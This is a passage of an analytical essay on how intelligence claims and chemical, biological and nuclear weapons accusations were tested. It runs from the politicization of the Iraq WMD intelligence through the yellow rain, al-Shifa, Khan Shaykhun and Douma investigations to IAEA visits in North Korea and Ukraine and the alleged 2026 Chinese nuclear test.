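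These findings were narrower than they may seem. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used intelligence. The Senate committee postponed that question to a second phase, and the White House refused to let the committee see the president's daily intelligence briefings. The second phase ended in June 2008, when the Democrats controlled the committee. *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* (Crail, 2008) reported the committee's conclusion that the intelligence of the time did not support several of the administration's claims about Iraq's weapons. The committee also examined two Pentagon offices that had compiled their own intelligence on Iraq.

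The answer depends partly on what counts as politicization. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner distinguishes direct politicization, in which leaders push analysts to change a conclusion, from indirect politicization, in which leaders signal what they want to hear and analysts adapt. Intelligence managers can also influence conclusions by rewarding the expected view. Without pressuring analysts, leaders can publish only the parts of their work that support the leaders' case, or bypass them and use raw reports.

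Direct pressure is rare in the record, but the Senate committee found one example, concerning Cuba. An under secretary of state berated an analyst who had objected to a line in his speech about Cuban biological weapons, and later asked to have the analyst removed from that work. The analyst kept the job, and the text of the speech changed.

Indirect pressure is more plausible in the Iraq case. The Energy Department's representative on the estimate denied any political pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. CIA weapons analysts described managers who rewarded the consensus view. After the invasion, two analysts pressed the agency to correct its errors and had to leave their centre. The commission still concluded that there had been no politicization, but it relied heavily on analysts' own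 accounts, and analysts who had adapted to what their superiors wanted might not have noticed.

Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, put much more weight on policy. In a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that the administration had decided on war without relying on the agencies' judgments and then used intelligence to win public support. Pillar bore some responsibility himself, because he had asked for the removal of "we" from the white paper. He later said that he regretted working on the paper.

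Rovner argues that leaders are most likely to politicize intelligence when they have publicly committed to a policy that faces serious opposition at home, because they then need the agencies to appear to agree. His argument fits the autumn of 2002 well, when Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, were trying to persuade doubtful legislatures and publics.

Britain's Chilcot inquiry, which reported in 2016, found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. But it concluded that Blair had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, that ministers and officials should have challenged the intelligence, and that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful options.

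Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures for the CIA, thought that the agencies' main conclusion was a reasonable inference from Saddam's past behaviour, and that better analysis would have made them less certain without reversing it. He doubted that pressure had caused the error, because the analysts had resisted strong pressure over whether Iraq was working with al-Qaeda. But he thought that the political climate had discouraged them from re-examining their views, since doing so would have brought them only trouble.

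The timing supports Jervis on how the errors began. The agencies started to raise their estimate of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, under President Bill Clinton, and the CIA's theory about the tubes dates from 2001. Foreign governments also made such errors without pressure from Washington. In November 2002 the foreign ministry of France, which opposed the war, told American diplomats that it believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger.

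Policy explains more of what happened next. The agencies' claims hardened from "could have" to "has" while the government was preparing for war, and the officials who wrote for the public removed doubts that their colleagues had put in writing. The inquiries found evidence of poor analysis, but that doesn't excuse removing the doubts, because those officials had access to the dissents. The CIA sent the White House written objections to the Niger claim less than four months before Bush repeated it.

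### Reforms and their later record

Some fixes were simple. The Pentagon's human intelligence service began attaching warnings to all earlier reports from a source it had found to be a fabricator. The council that writes the national estimates began asking the collecting agencies to evaluate their own sources. The commission found that the council was more candid about gaps and disagreements in its newer estimates.

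Congress went further in December 2004, in a law that responded mainly to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies and required safeguards for analysts' objectivity. In 2007 the director's office issued common standards that require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, state their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. After the Butler review, Britain appointed a head of profession for intelligence analysis and strengthened the checks on its sources.

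There is some evidence that analysts became more independent. In December 2007 the American intelligence agencies announced that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons work in 2003, which embarrassed an administration pressing for tougher action against Iran. In 2021 they published a divided assessment of the origin of Covid-19 and stated how confident the different agencies were. It is unclear how much of this was due to the new rules and how much to the memory of Iraq.

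The rules do not protect analysts' jobs. In March 2025 President Trump invoked a wartime law to deport alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, claiming the gang was acting for Venezuela's government. In April the National Intelligence Council, which writes the national estimates, concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang's movements to the United States. The FBI partly disagreed. According to press reports of internal emails, an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had asked for changes so that nobody could use the document against her or the president. The council kept its main conclusion. In May, Gabbard dismissed its acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence.

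In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier a leaked preliminary assessment from the agency had suggested that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while Trump was saying they had destroyed it. The Pentagon gave no detailed reason for the dismissal.

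The dismissals are well established, but the motives are not. The timing suggests a link to the officials' assessments, particularly for Collins and Langan-Riekhof, who were removed about a week after the Venezuela assessment was made public. Whatever the real cause, analysts who believe the officials were dismissed over those assessments have a reason to soften the next one.

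## Why do chemical weapons accusations stay disputed after they are investigated?

The inspectors in Iraq found that the accusers were wrong, but investigators in Syria found that Bashar al-Assad's government had used chemical weapons, as its enemies claimed. Assad's government and its ally Russia called the findings fabricated, and some Western journalists and academics agreed. Doubters could also point to two earlier cases in which the United States had made a chemical or toxin weapons charge while controlling nearly all the evidence.

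### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain and left people vomiting and bleeding. The evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, on which a University of Minnesota laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons made by certain moulds. In 1982 the State Department blamed the Soviet Union and its allies for more than 10,000 deaths from chemical and toxin attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan.

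Investigators judge a sample partly by its chain of custody, the record of everyone who held it between collection and the laboratory. The yellow rain samples had a poor chain of custody. No inspector saw anyone collect them. Refugees and resistance fighters carried most of them through warm, humid country where mould could grow, and often handed them over weeks after the alleged attack.

American officials also had few control samples from places where nobody had reported an attack. Such samples show how much of a substance would be present anyway. Officials had assumed that these toxins did not occur naturally in the region at such levels, but a Canadian team later found traces of them in the blood of people in Thailand who had reported no attack. Tests of AI models need controls too. If a score is supposed to show that a model can automate research, testers should first find out how often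 models that plainly cannot do so get the same score.

Other laboratories then failed to repeat the finding. The US Army's chemical laboratory found no trichothecenes in more than 80 samples, and Britain's chemical defence laboratory at Porton Down found none either. Nearly all the positive results came from Minnesota.

The yellow spots turned out to be mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviet Union had mixed pollen into the weapon to help carry the toxin into people's lungs. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen grains came from local plants and were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Asian honeybees leave their nests in large groups to defecate, and the droppings fall as a shower of yellow spots. Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley were caught in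 one of these showers in Thailand in 1984.

Bees explain the spots but not the reported illnesses and deaths. The refugees had fled a war, and some may have suffered from other weapons or from disease. An American team that interviewed refugees between 1983 and 1985 found that many accounts were second-hand and that some witnesses changed their stories. UN experts had tried to investigate earlier, but the governments of Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan kept them out. In 1982 the experts reported that they could neither confirm nor dismiss the charge.

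The Soviet denial was also poor. Soviet scientists claimed that American herbicides had spread elephant grass across Vietnam, and that toxic mould from the grass had blown into neighbouring countries. A government can give an implausible explanation even when it is innocent.

The US government has never withdrawn the accusation. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified records and argued that they strongly supported some use of chemical or biological weapons, though not enough for a definitive judgment. They could be right even though the toxin evidence Haig announced has been discredited.

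### One soil sample from Khartoum

Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August 1998, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and to the production of the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was soil that a CIA agent had collected just outside the factory months earlier. A private laboratory found that the soil contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX.

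The CIA did not publish a chain of custody, results from control samples or confirmation by a second laboratory. A hypothetical example shows why a second laboratory matters. An intelligence service tests soil from 101 factories, one of which makes a nerve agent ingredient, and its laboratory wrongly reports the ingredient in 2% of clean samples. The service should expect two false positives and one true one, so a positive result has a one in three chance of being right. If a second, independent laboratory with the same error rate must agree, the expected number of false positives falls to 0.04, and a positive result is right about 96% of the time.

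But the second laboratory can catch only laboratory mistakes. If the agent who collected the soil had contaminated it or taken it from somewhere else, both laboratories would find EMPTA.

American officials also got basic facts about the factory wrong. They first said it made no commercial products, but it made medicines for people and animals. They also did not know that a businessman named Salah Idris had bought it five months earlier. Idris hired the Boston University chemist Thomas Tullius, whose samples from the ruins contained neither EMPTA nor the substance it breaks down into. That evidence has weaknesses too, because Idris paid for it and Tullius took the samples after the explosions. Washington froze Idris's bank deposits, then released them in 1999 rather than defend the freeze in court.

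Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send investigators, and the United States opposed the request. Officials who had recommended the strike kept defending it. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission noted that no independent evidence had emerged to corroborate the CIA's assessment.

### Khan Shaykhun and the end of the joint investigation

On 4 April 2017 the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in northern Syria. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it said the attack had come from.

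Two international bodies then investigated. The Fact-Finding Mission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, could establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. A Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the UN, had the task of identifying who was responsible. This division caused confusion. The British journalist Peter Hitchens treated the two bodies' reports as rivals, as though someone had ordered the second because the first was unsatisfactory. Al-Bab, a website on Middle Eastern politics, replied that he had misunderstood the process, since the bodies were answering different questions.

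In October 2017 the joint investigators said they were confident the Syrian government had released the sarin. An aerial bomb had made the crater, Syrian aircraft had been nearby, and impurities in the sarin suggested that its ingredients came from Syria's old stockpile. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town and that people in rebel territory had supplied the samples from the site. These were fair complaints about chain of custody, but OPCW staff had watched doctors take samples from victims in Turkey, and the Syrian government had handed over its own samples from Khan Shaykhun, which also contained sarin.

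The investigators also reported that hospital records listed 57 patients as arriving before the attack. They said this could point to staging or to poor record-keeping in the chaos. They did not determine which, but judged that it did not outweigh the other evidence.

By then the investigation was nearly over. The Security Council, including Russia, had unanimously created the joint mechanism in 2015, and the mechanism had blamed both Syrian forces and the Islamic State group for attacks. Russia vetoed a renewal of its mandate two days before the Khan Shaykhun finding came out, and vetoed two more attempts in November. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), its head, Fernando Arias, said that Council members "faced disagreements" and that several important cases were left without an investigation.

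Supporters of attribution took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. Sixty-five states, a third of the membership, asked for a special session of its conference, and in June 2018 a majority told the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. Arias created an Investigation and Identification Team. He recalled that the conference would never have given his staff such authority in every country, so attribution outside Syria still needs a separate decision. Russia argued that even the Syrian decision exceeded the organisation's legal powers, and later repeated this when the team asked it for evidence.

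### Strikes before inspectors reached Douma

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against the rebel-held city of Douma near Damascus, residents reported a chemical attack. Witnesses later told inspectors that 43 people had died. Syria denied responsibility and accused the media wing of the rebel group Jaysh al-Islam of inventing the incident. On 10 April Syria asked the OPCW to send a team urgently, so no other state had to demand a challenge inspection.

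The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets on 14 April without waiting for the inspectors, who entered the country that day. An American official said that significant information pointed to sarin as well as chlorine. Three months later the OPCW (2018) reported that laboratories had found no nerve agents or their breakdown products in the samples it had given priority. The sarin claim was therefore probably wrong, but later investigations found that people had died in a chlorine attack.

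The strikes affected how people received the results, though not the samples themselves. Three governments had publicly committed to a conclusion before any inspector reached Douma, so defenders of Assad could claim, as Al-Bab (2019) describes, that the organisation had manipulated evidence to help justify the airstrikes.

The inspectors did not reach a site until 21 April, and some Western officials suspected Syria and Russia of causing the delay. The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019) gives good reasons to be cautious about that suspicion. Syrian and Russian officials warned of mines, explosives and hidden fighters, and the UN's security staff agreed. When a UN security team scouted the sites on 18 April, it met a hostile crowd and came under gunfire. But Syrian officials did refuse to open some locked apartments in the building where most of the victims had died, saying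 they lacked the authority. The inspectors also lost important evidence because of the delay. Families or officials had already buried the dead, and nobody had kept autopsy records.

### What the fact-finding report concluded

The mission published its final report on 1 March 2019. It found "reasonable grounds" that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It said the chemical was "likely" chlorine gas and that two yellow industrial cylinders at the scene were a "possible" source. Each conclusion was weaker than the one before. The mission defined reasonable grounds as a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information, tending to show that an event happened. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction.

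Chain of custody in Douma was far better than in the earlier cases. Inspectors collected all the environmental samples from the city themselves, sealed them, and filmed the process with Syrian officials watching. At the OPCW's laboratory, staff later unpacked and divided the samples in front of a Syrian representative, sent portions to outside laboratories and gave Syria a portion. Tests showed that the wood, concrete and other material had been in contact with a reactive form of chlorine.

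Syria and Russia sent long lists of objections, and the OPCW (2019) published its answers. Syria complained that blood plasma samples had no chain of custody. The organisation replied that its staff had collected four of the eleven samples and that witnesses had supplied the other seven, which it could vouch for only from the moment it received them. It said it gave such samples less weight the further they were from their source. The gap in custody matters less than Syria suggested, because the finding of chlorine rested mainly on samples inspectors had collected on site.

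Russia complained that the organisation had divided the environmental samples in the Netherlands and given Syria its share only after six months of pressure. The organisation pointed out that its agreement with Syria let it decide which samples to take. That does not excuse a long delay, but Syria did get material its own chemists could test.

Syria also objected that the mission had interviewed 26 of its 39 witnesses outside the country and had not identified them. The mission replied that it had to protect witnesses and that its mandate set no geographical limit. An opponent of the government might not have spoken freely in Damascus, but the accused can't easily challenge anonymous testimony given abroad.

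Syria also asked why the mission had not treated a yellow cylinder in a rebel warehouse in Douma as a source of the chlorine. The mission had listed the cylinder in its report and found that it differed from the other two, which had metal frames and fins attached. The mission judged that the warehouse had mostly been used to make explosives.

Some of the best criticism came from outside the two governments. The Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers, convened a panel whose *Analytical Points* (2019) noted that the mission had collected control samples but had not reported their results. The mission had also based its conclusion on the "levels" of chlorinated chemicals without stating those levels. The panel was hostile to the OPCW, but the gap it identified was real, because without those figures readers could not tell a chlorine attack from ordinary background contamination.

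### The leaked engineering assessment

The most damaging dispute was about how the cylinders had arrived. One lay on a rooftop over a hole in the concrete, and the other lay on a bed beneath a hole in the ceiling. The Syrian air force was the obvious suspect if a helicopter had dropped them, because the rebels had no aircraft, but the scene was staged if somebody had carried them in.

The mission's published report drew on three outside experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, who found the damage consistent with falling cylinders. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* reported that independent analysts thought several details fitted an air drop, and that the mission had noted signs of tampering at the site.

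In May 2019, a group of British academics critical of Western claims about Syria published an internal OPCW engineering assessment on its website. The inspector who wrote it thought it more probable that somebody had placed the two cylinders found in Douma by hand than that they had been dropped from aircraft. The OPCW calls him Inspector A, but Syria and Russia identified him as Ian Henderson, and he spoke publicly about his work. According to SABC News, OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias said the fact-finding mission had left the document out of its report because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's remit.

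This explanation is unconvincing because the mission's final report summarised the outside experts' three studies of how the cylinders made the holes, which also bore on attribution. The report would have been more persuasive if it had also summarised the dissenting assessment and explained why the mission preferred the other three.

The organisation instead investigated the leak. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that Inspector A had ignored an instruction to stop contacting outsiders, told two university professors that the organisation had officially engaged them, and given them a USB drive of highly classified files. The report found too little evidence to show that he had sent the assessment to the website. It also found that he had played a minor supporting role and had not seen the witness interviews, laboratory results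 and expert studies that came in later.

Those findings are about Henderson's conduct, and an inspector who breaks secrecy rules can still get a calculation right. When Syria asked why nobody had addressed the assessment itself, the OPCW confirmed that the inquiry had not set out to judge its content. *Note Verbal* (2020), from Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW, records this exchange and raises other good questions. One is why a notification to Syria had listed Henderson with the team if he was not part of the mission. The OPCW replied only that the inquiry had found that he was not a member. Henderson had also claimed that, apart from one paramedic, nobody who had gone to Douma helped to draft the final report. The OPCW's reply did not address this.

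A second dissenter, Inspector B, belonged to the mission but never left its command post in Damascus. The inquiry found that he raised concerns about a draft of the interim report and then agreed in writing to the published version. His contract ended in August 2018, before most of the analysis. In a statement to a UN meeting that Russia called in January 2020, however, Henderson said that by July 2018 the team seriously doubted whether a chemical attack had taken place (United Nations, 2020).

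### The 2023 attribution

The attribution team restarted its work on Douma with new experts. In January 2023 the OPCW (2023) concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. The team found that the cylinder on the roof burst and killed 43 people, whom it identified by name, while the one in the bedroom leaked slowly and caused mild injuries.

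The team took seriously the Syrian and Russian claim that the attack was staged. Under that theory, rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation, might have brought in bodies, placed the cylinders by hand, and splashed bleach or pesticide around. The team checked what traces each step would have left.

The chemical evidence was strongly against bleach. Laboratories found highly chlorinated compounds near the rooftop cylinder and in the room below it, and less chlorinated ones on the street. Background contamination would not normally produce that pattern, so this partly addresses the earlier complaint about levels. Softwood at both locations contained the same two chemical markers of chlorine gas. A forger would have had to produce the right pattern in two buildings without knowing where inspectors would take samples, and no scientific publication had yet described how softwood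 forms those markers.

People who carried out the bodies in the early hours of 8 April filmed some in full rigor mortis, which meant that death had occurred within roughly the previous 9 to 16 hours. The team saw no wounds that suggested shelling. According to leaked minutes from 2018, toxicologists had told the fact-finders that the symptoms did not match chlorine. A toxicologist new to the case later concluded that the symptoms matched a sudden, very high dose of chlorine, and that the seizures came from lack of oxygen.

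The engineers simulated almost 80,000 trajectories and found that the cylinder must have fallen at least 140 metres to cause the damage in the bedroom roof. The only neighbouring building tall enough to throw it from was about 15 metres higher than the roof. Ignoring air resistance, a 15-metre fall would give the cylinder roughly a ninth of the energy of a 140-metre fall. They also found that the hole was large enough for the cylinder and that it could have bounced from the floor onto the bed, which answered two of the main arguments that the scene was staged.

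Russia had argued that Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 metres over towns, for fear of ground fire, but that the cylinder found in the bedroom must have fallen from less than 1,000 metres. The team replied that the helicopters could fly that low, that the attack came after sunset, and that the rebels no longer used the one anti-aircraft missile system they had captured.

Observers recorded five Mi-8/17 helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase, 32 kilometres away, between 19:00 and 19:23, and at least five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. At top speed the flight takes just under eight minutes. Of the seven airbases in range, only Dumayr was active then. Syria and Russia controlled the airspace, and both flew Mi-8/17s, but the investigators had no conclusive information that Russia was flying any of those over Douma. They had earlier documented Syrian helicopters dropping similar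 cylinders on two other towns.

The team also left out some evidence that would have helped its case. At least two sources described Syrian officers at Dumayr discussing chlorine munitions that evening. The team found them credible but could not corroborate their account to its standard. It also set aside a supposed radio transcript that had the wrong time. It could not say who had given the order or whether one helicopter or two had carried the cylinders. It has no power to assign criminal guilt or to rule that a state has broken the Convention, and leaves those decisions to courts and the OPCW's member states.

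The 2023 finding has weak points. Syria refused the team access to Douma, so the team relied on samples that the earlier mission had collected 14 to 18 days after the attack. Much of the flight evidence came from observers whose names the team kept secret, and outsiders cannot check their records. Syria and Russia did not supply official flight data that could have contradicted the observers' records.

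Syria had also told the organisation in 2018 that it was keeping both cylinders in a secure place for its own investigation. In July 2021 it announced that they no longer existed. According to Al-Bab (2021), Syria blamed Israeli airstrikes and did not answer three letters asking about the damage. If the cylinders had proved that rebels staged the attack, they would have been the best evidence in Syria's defence.

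### Calling the evidence fabricated

Syria used the word "fabricated" in 2021 to reject the finding that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Outsiders learn no more from that word than from any other denial. They can learn more by asking who collected the evidence and whether anyone else was able to test it.

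| Accusation | Who collected the main samples | What outside checks found | Where the charge stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Refugees and resistance fighters | Army and British laboratories found no toxins | Toxin evidence collapsed; never withdrawn |
| Al-Shifa, 1998 | A CIA agent | Nobody published a second test of the soil; the owner's samples were clean | Uncorroborated; never withdrawn |
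| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | People in the town, doctors in Turkey and the Syrian government | Sarin in samples from both sides | Supported; Syria and Russia rejected it |
| Douma, 2018 | OPCW inspectors, with Syrian officials present | Chlorine markers, then new studies by fresh experts | Supported; Syria and Russia rejected it |

The accused's response when asked to prove the alleged fabrication also helps in judging the dispute. Russia's foreign minister had claimed to have "irrefutable evidence" that Douma was staged. When the attribution team asked Russia for relevant information in January 2022, Russia replied that the team had no legal standing and sent nothing. Syria never answered the team's request of December 2021. Sudan, by contrast, asked for an investigation and let outside chemists dig.

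The Syrian and Russian accounts also shifted. In April 2018 a Russian general said that witnesses, samples and site visits had not shown any use of poisonous substances. A year later Russia did not dispute that the cylinders might have held chlorine, and in 2021 Syria called them "chlorine cylinders". Staging remained possible in principle, but these later positions made it much harder to claim that no chemical had been present.

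The OPCW's critics were not necessarily dishonest. Some raised serious questions, and the organisation answered several of them late or not at all. A gap in an investigation is a reason to be less certain of its conclusion, but a claim of forgery needs some sign that somebody forged something, and the attribution team found none.

### After Assad

Rebels led by Ahmad al-Sharaa overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to inspectors. The OPCW (2026) reported that it had re-established a permanent presence in Syria and that its fact-finders had resumed work there in November 2025. They have interviewed witnesses about allegations still under investigation.

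The attribution team had worked from abroad until then. The former government denied it entry and information, while the new one gave it full access, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, SNHR (2026). On 21 January 2026 the team issued its fifth report, which named the Syrian air force as the perpetrator of an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 (OPCW, 2026). This was the team's first investigation with Syrian cooperation, according to Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026). The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, credited the new authorities with helping the investigators.

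When Syria joined the Convention in 2013, it declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that its teams had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several other places (Associated Press, 2026). *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) notes that some of the rockets resembled those used in the sarin attack that killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, in August 2013. Assad's government and Russia had blamed rebels for that attack. The discovery of similar rockets in Assad's hidden stocks makes that harder to believe, but it does not show who fired the ones in 2013.

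Syria has begun to destroy the weapons the inspectors found, starting with 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). On 24 November, OPCW director-general Sabrina Dallafior told member states that the organisation's teams had verified the bombs' destruction in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Two days later, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, also under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, Syrian state news agency, 2026).

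These finds prove that Assad's government lied about its stockpile, which makes its other denials less credible. They are only indirect evidence about Douma, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical and a hidden bomb elsewhere does not show who dropped two gas cylinders there in April 2018. Flight logs from Dumayr or testimony from officers who served there could resolve more of the dispute. The new government has a reason to hand over such records, but its leaders fought Assad and might select the ones that incriminate him. Inspectors would therefore have to check each document's origin as carefully as they checked the samples.

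## When has an inspection settled an accusation, and when could none be held?

Inspectors reached the scene in Douma two weeks after the attack, and governments argued about their findings for years. Visits to North Korea in 1999 and Ukraine in 2022 gave clearer answers, because the visitors went to named places and looked for things that would have been hard to hide. In two other disputes, nobody had a usable right to send inspectors. Russia invoked a treaty with no inspectorate when it complained in 2022 about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the United States accused China in 2026 of breaking a nuclear test ban that has never entered into force.

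### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon. In return the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. In August 1998 The New York Times reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground construction site at Kumchang-ri, northwest of Yongbyon. Officials suspected it would hold a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, either of which would have broken the deal.

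The 1994 deal let the IAEA watch the frozen plants but gave nobody an immediate right to visit a new suspect site, so Washington had to bargain for access. North Korea first asked for $300 million. In November the American envoy Charles Kartman said there was compelling evidence the site was nuclear, and officials then said the evidence was strong but not conclusive. Congress threatened to cut off money for the fuel oil. In March 1999 the two governments agreed on one visit that May, another a year later and more if doubts remained. The United States promised help with growing potatoes and sent a large amount of food aid, which it said was not a payment.

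An American team spent several days in North Korea in May and found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex. In June, after a technical review, the State Department announced that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction. The tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon and poorly suited to a plutonium plant. The department added that it could not rule out that the site was intended for some other nuclear use. A second team visited in May 2000 and found no changes.

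North Korea had nine months between the newspaper report and the first visit, which was enough time to remove equipment. But making the tunnels smaller would have taken a lot of work, which American satellites had a good chance of detecting. The delay therefore hardly weakened the finding about a reactor, which rested mainly on the tunnels' dimensions. It did weaken any conclusion about smaller equipment, so the department was right to be cautious about other uses.

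The Clinton administration accepted the result, and it had reasons to want to. It was trying to save the 1994 deal, and its envoy William Perry arrived in Pyongyang just after the team left. The inspectors were also American, so the administration had no foreign team to distrust. But when the accuser does the inspecting, other countries have only its word for what the team saw, which would matter a great deal if the team reported finding a reactor.

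The visits settled a question about one site. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, and in 2010 the country showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges at Yongbyon.

### Eleven days over a "dirty bomb"

On 23 October 2022 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, told several Western counterparts by telephone that Ukraine might set off a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France rejected the claim the same day and warned Russia not to use it as a pretext for escalation. Russia's foreign ministry published a photograph of what it presented as bomb material. Slovenia's government replied that its waste agency had taken the picture in 2010 and that it showed old smoke detectors.

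The next day a Russian general, Igor Kirillov, named two places where he said the work was under way, a nuclear research institute in Kyiv and a uranium processing plant at Zhovti Vody. Ukraine invited the IAEA to inspect them. By 3 November its inspectors had finished at both sites and at a rocket factory in Dnipro. They reported no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials, and their environmental samples did not change that conclusion.

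The inspectors could move this fast because Ukraine already had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Ukraine had declared its nuclear material, and the agency had visited one of the two institutions only a month earlier, so inspectors knew what should be there and could look for discrepancies. They also didn't have to negotiate access, because Ukraine had asked them to come.

The inspectors' finding was narrower than many people took it to be. The IAEA's accounts cover uranium, plutonium and thorium, but not the caesium or cobalt in hospital and industrial equipment, which someone could use to build a dirty bomb. Visits to three sites also could not clear a whole country. But the visits did test Kirillov's allegation, and he was wrong about the places he named.

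Russia did not withdraw the charge. On 27 October, before the inspectors had started, President Putin said he supported a visit as soon as possible and accused Kyiv of covering up the traces. That gave him an explanation in advance for the inspectors finding nothing. Russian officials made similar claims in later years. The visits helped other governments more, because they now had a finding from an agency to which Russia belongs.

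### A treaty with nobody to send

In the same weeks Russia made its other complaint about Ukraine, that American-funded laboratories there were developing biological weapons. Its officials had been saying this since March 2022. The United States had supported Ukrainian laboratories since 2005, through a programme that grew out of efforts to secure Soviet weapons materials. The Pentagon put the total at about $200 million for 46 facilities and said the money went to public health and safety.

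Most of Russia's evidence concerned real activities with ordinary explanations. Russian officials presented lists of pathogens, studies of diseases carried by birds and bats, and orders to destroy samples after the invasion. They called the destruction a cover-up. The World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous pathogens so that the fighting could not release them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had no mandate to investigate one.

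The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but created no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspectors, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, as UN experts tried to do with the yellow rain allegations, but that power does not cover a laboratory accused of preparing them.

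Russia used both procedures the convention offers. It asked for a formal consultative meeting, which members held in Geneva in August and September 2022. They had held only one before, in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions at length. Most governments that took a position found the answers satisfactory, but the meeting ended without conclusions because it could adopt them only by consensus.

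On 24 October Russia took its complaint to the Security Council, the first time any member had used that part of the convention. It proposed a commission of the Council's fifteen members, so Russia would have been one of the investigators. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten countries abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

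No independent inspector has examined the Ukrainian laboratories in response to Russia's charge. Russia never produced persuasive evidence, so the lack of an inspection is no reason to believe the charge. But Ukraine had no quick way to clear itself, whereas the IAEA was able to report on Russia's dirty bomb claim a day after the Council's vote.

Even with inspectors, an accusation about biological weapons would have been harder to test. A laboratory that keeps anthrax to diagnose sick cattle has much in common with one that keeps it for a weapon. Inspectors would have had to study the quantities kept, the growing equipment, the records and the purpose of each experiment. In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification.

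### A small signal near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026, the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a nuclear test on the afternoon of 22 June 2020, but he gave no measurements. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) pointed out that the State Department's compliance report of April 2025 had not mentioned the alleged test.

On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that was almost certainly a single explosion. Yeaw declined to say how large the test might have been or whether the government had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

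The same day, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2026) reported that its monitoring network had recorded two events 12 seconds apart at 09:18 UTC. Both were far below the network's floor of about 500 tonnes of TNT, so the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, could not say what had caused them. Eleven days earlier he had said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The two statements are compatible, but Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, thought it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned the events at first.

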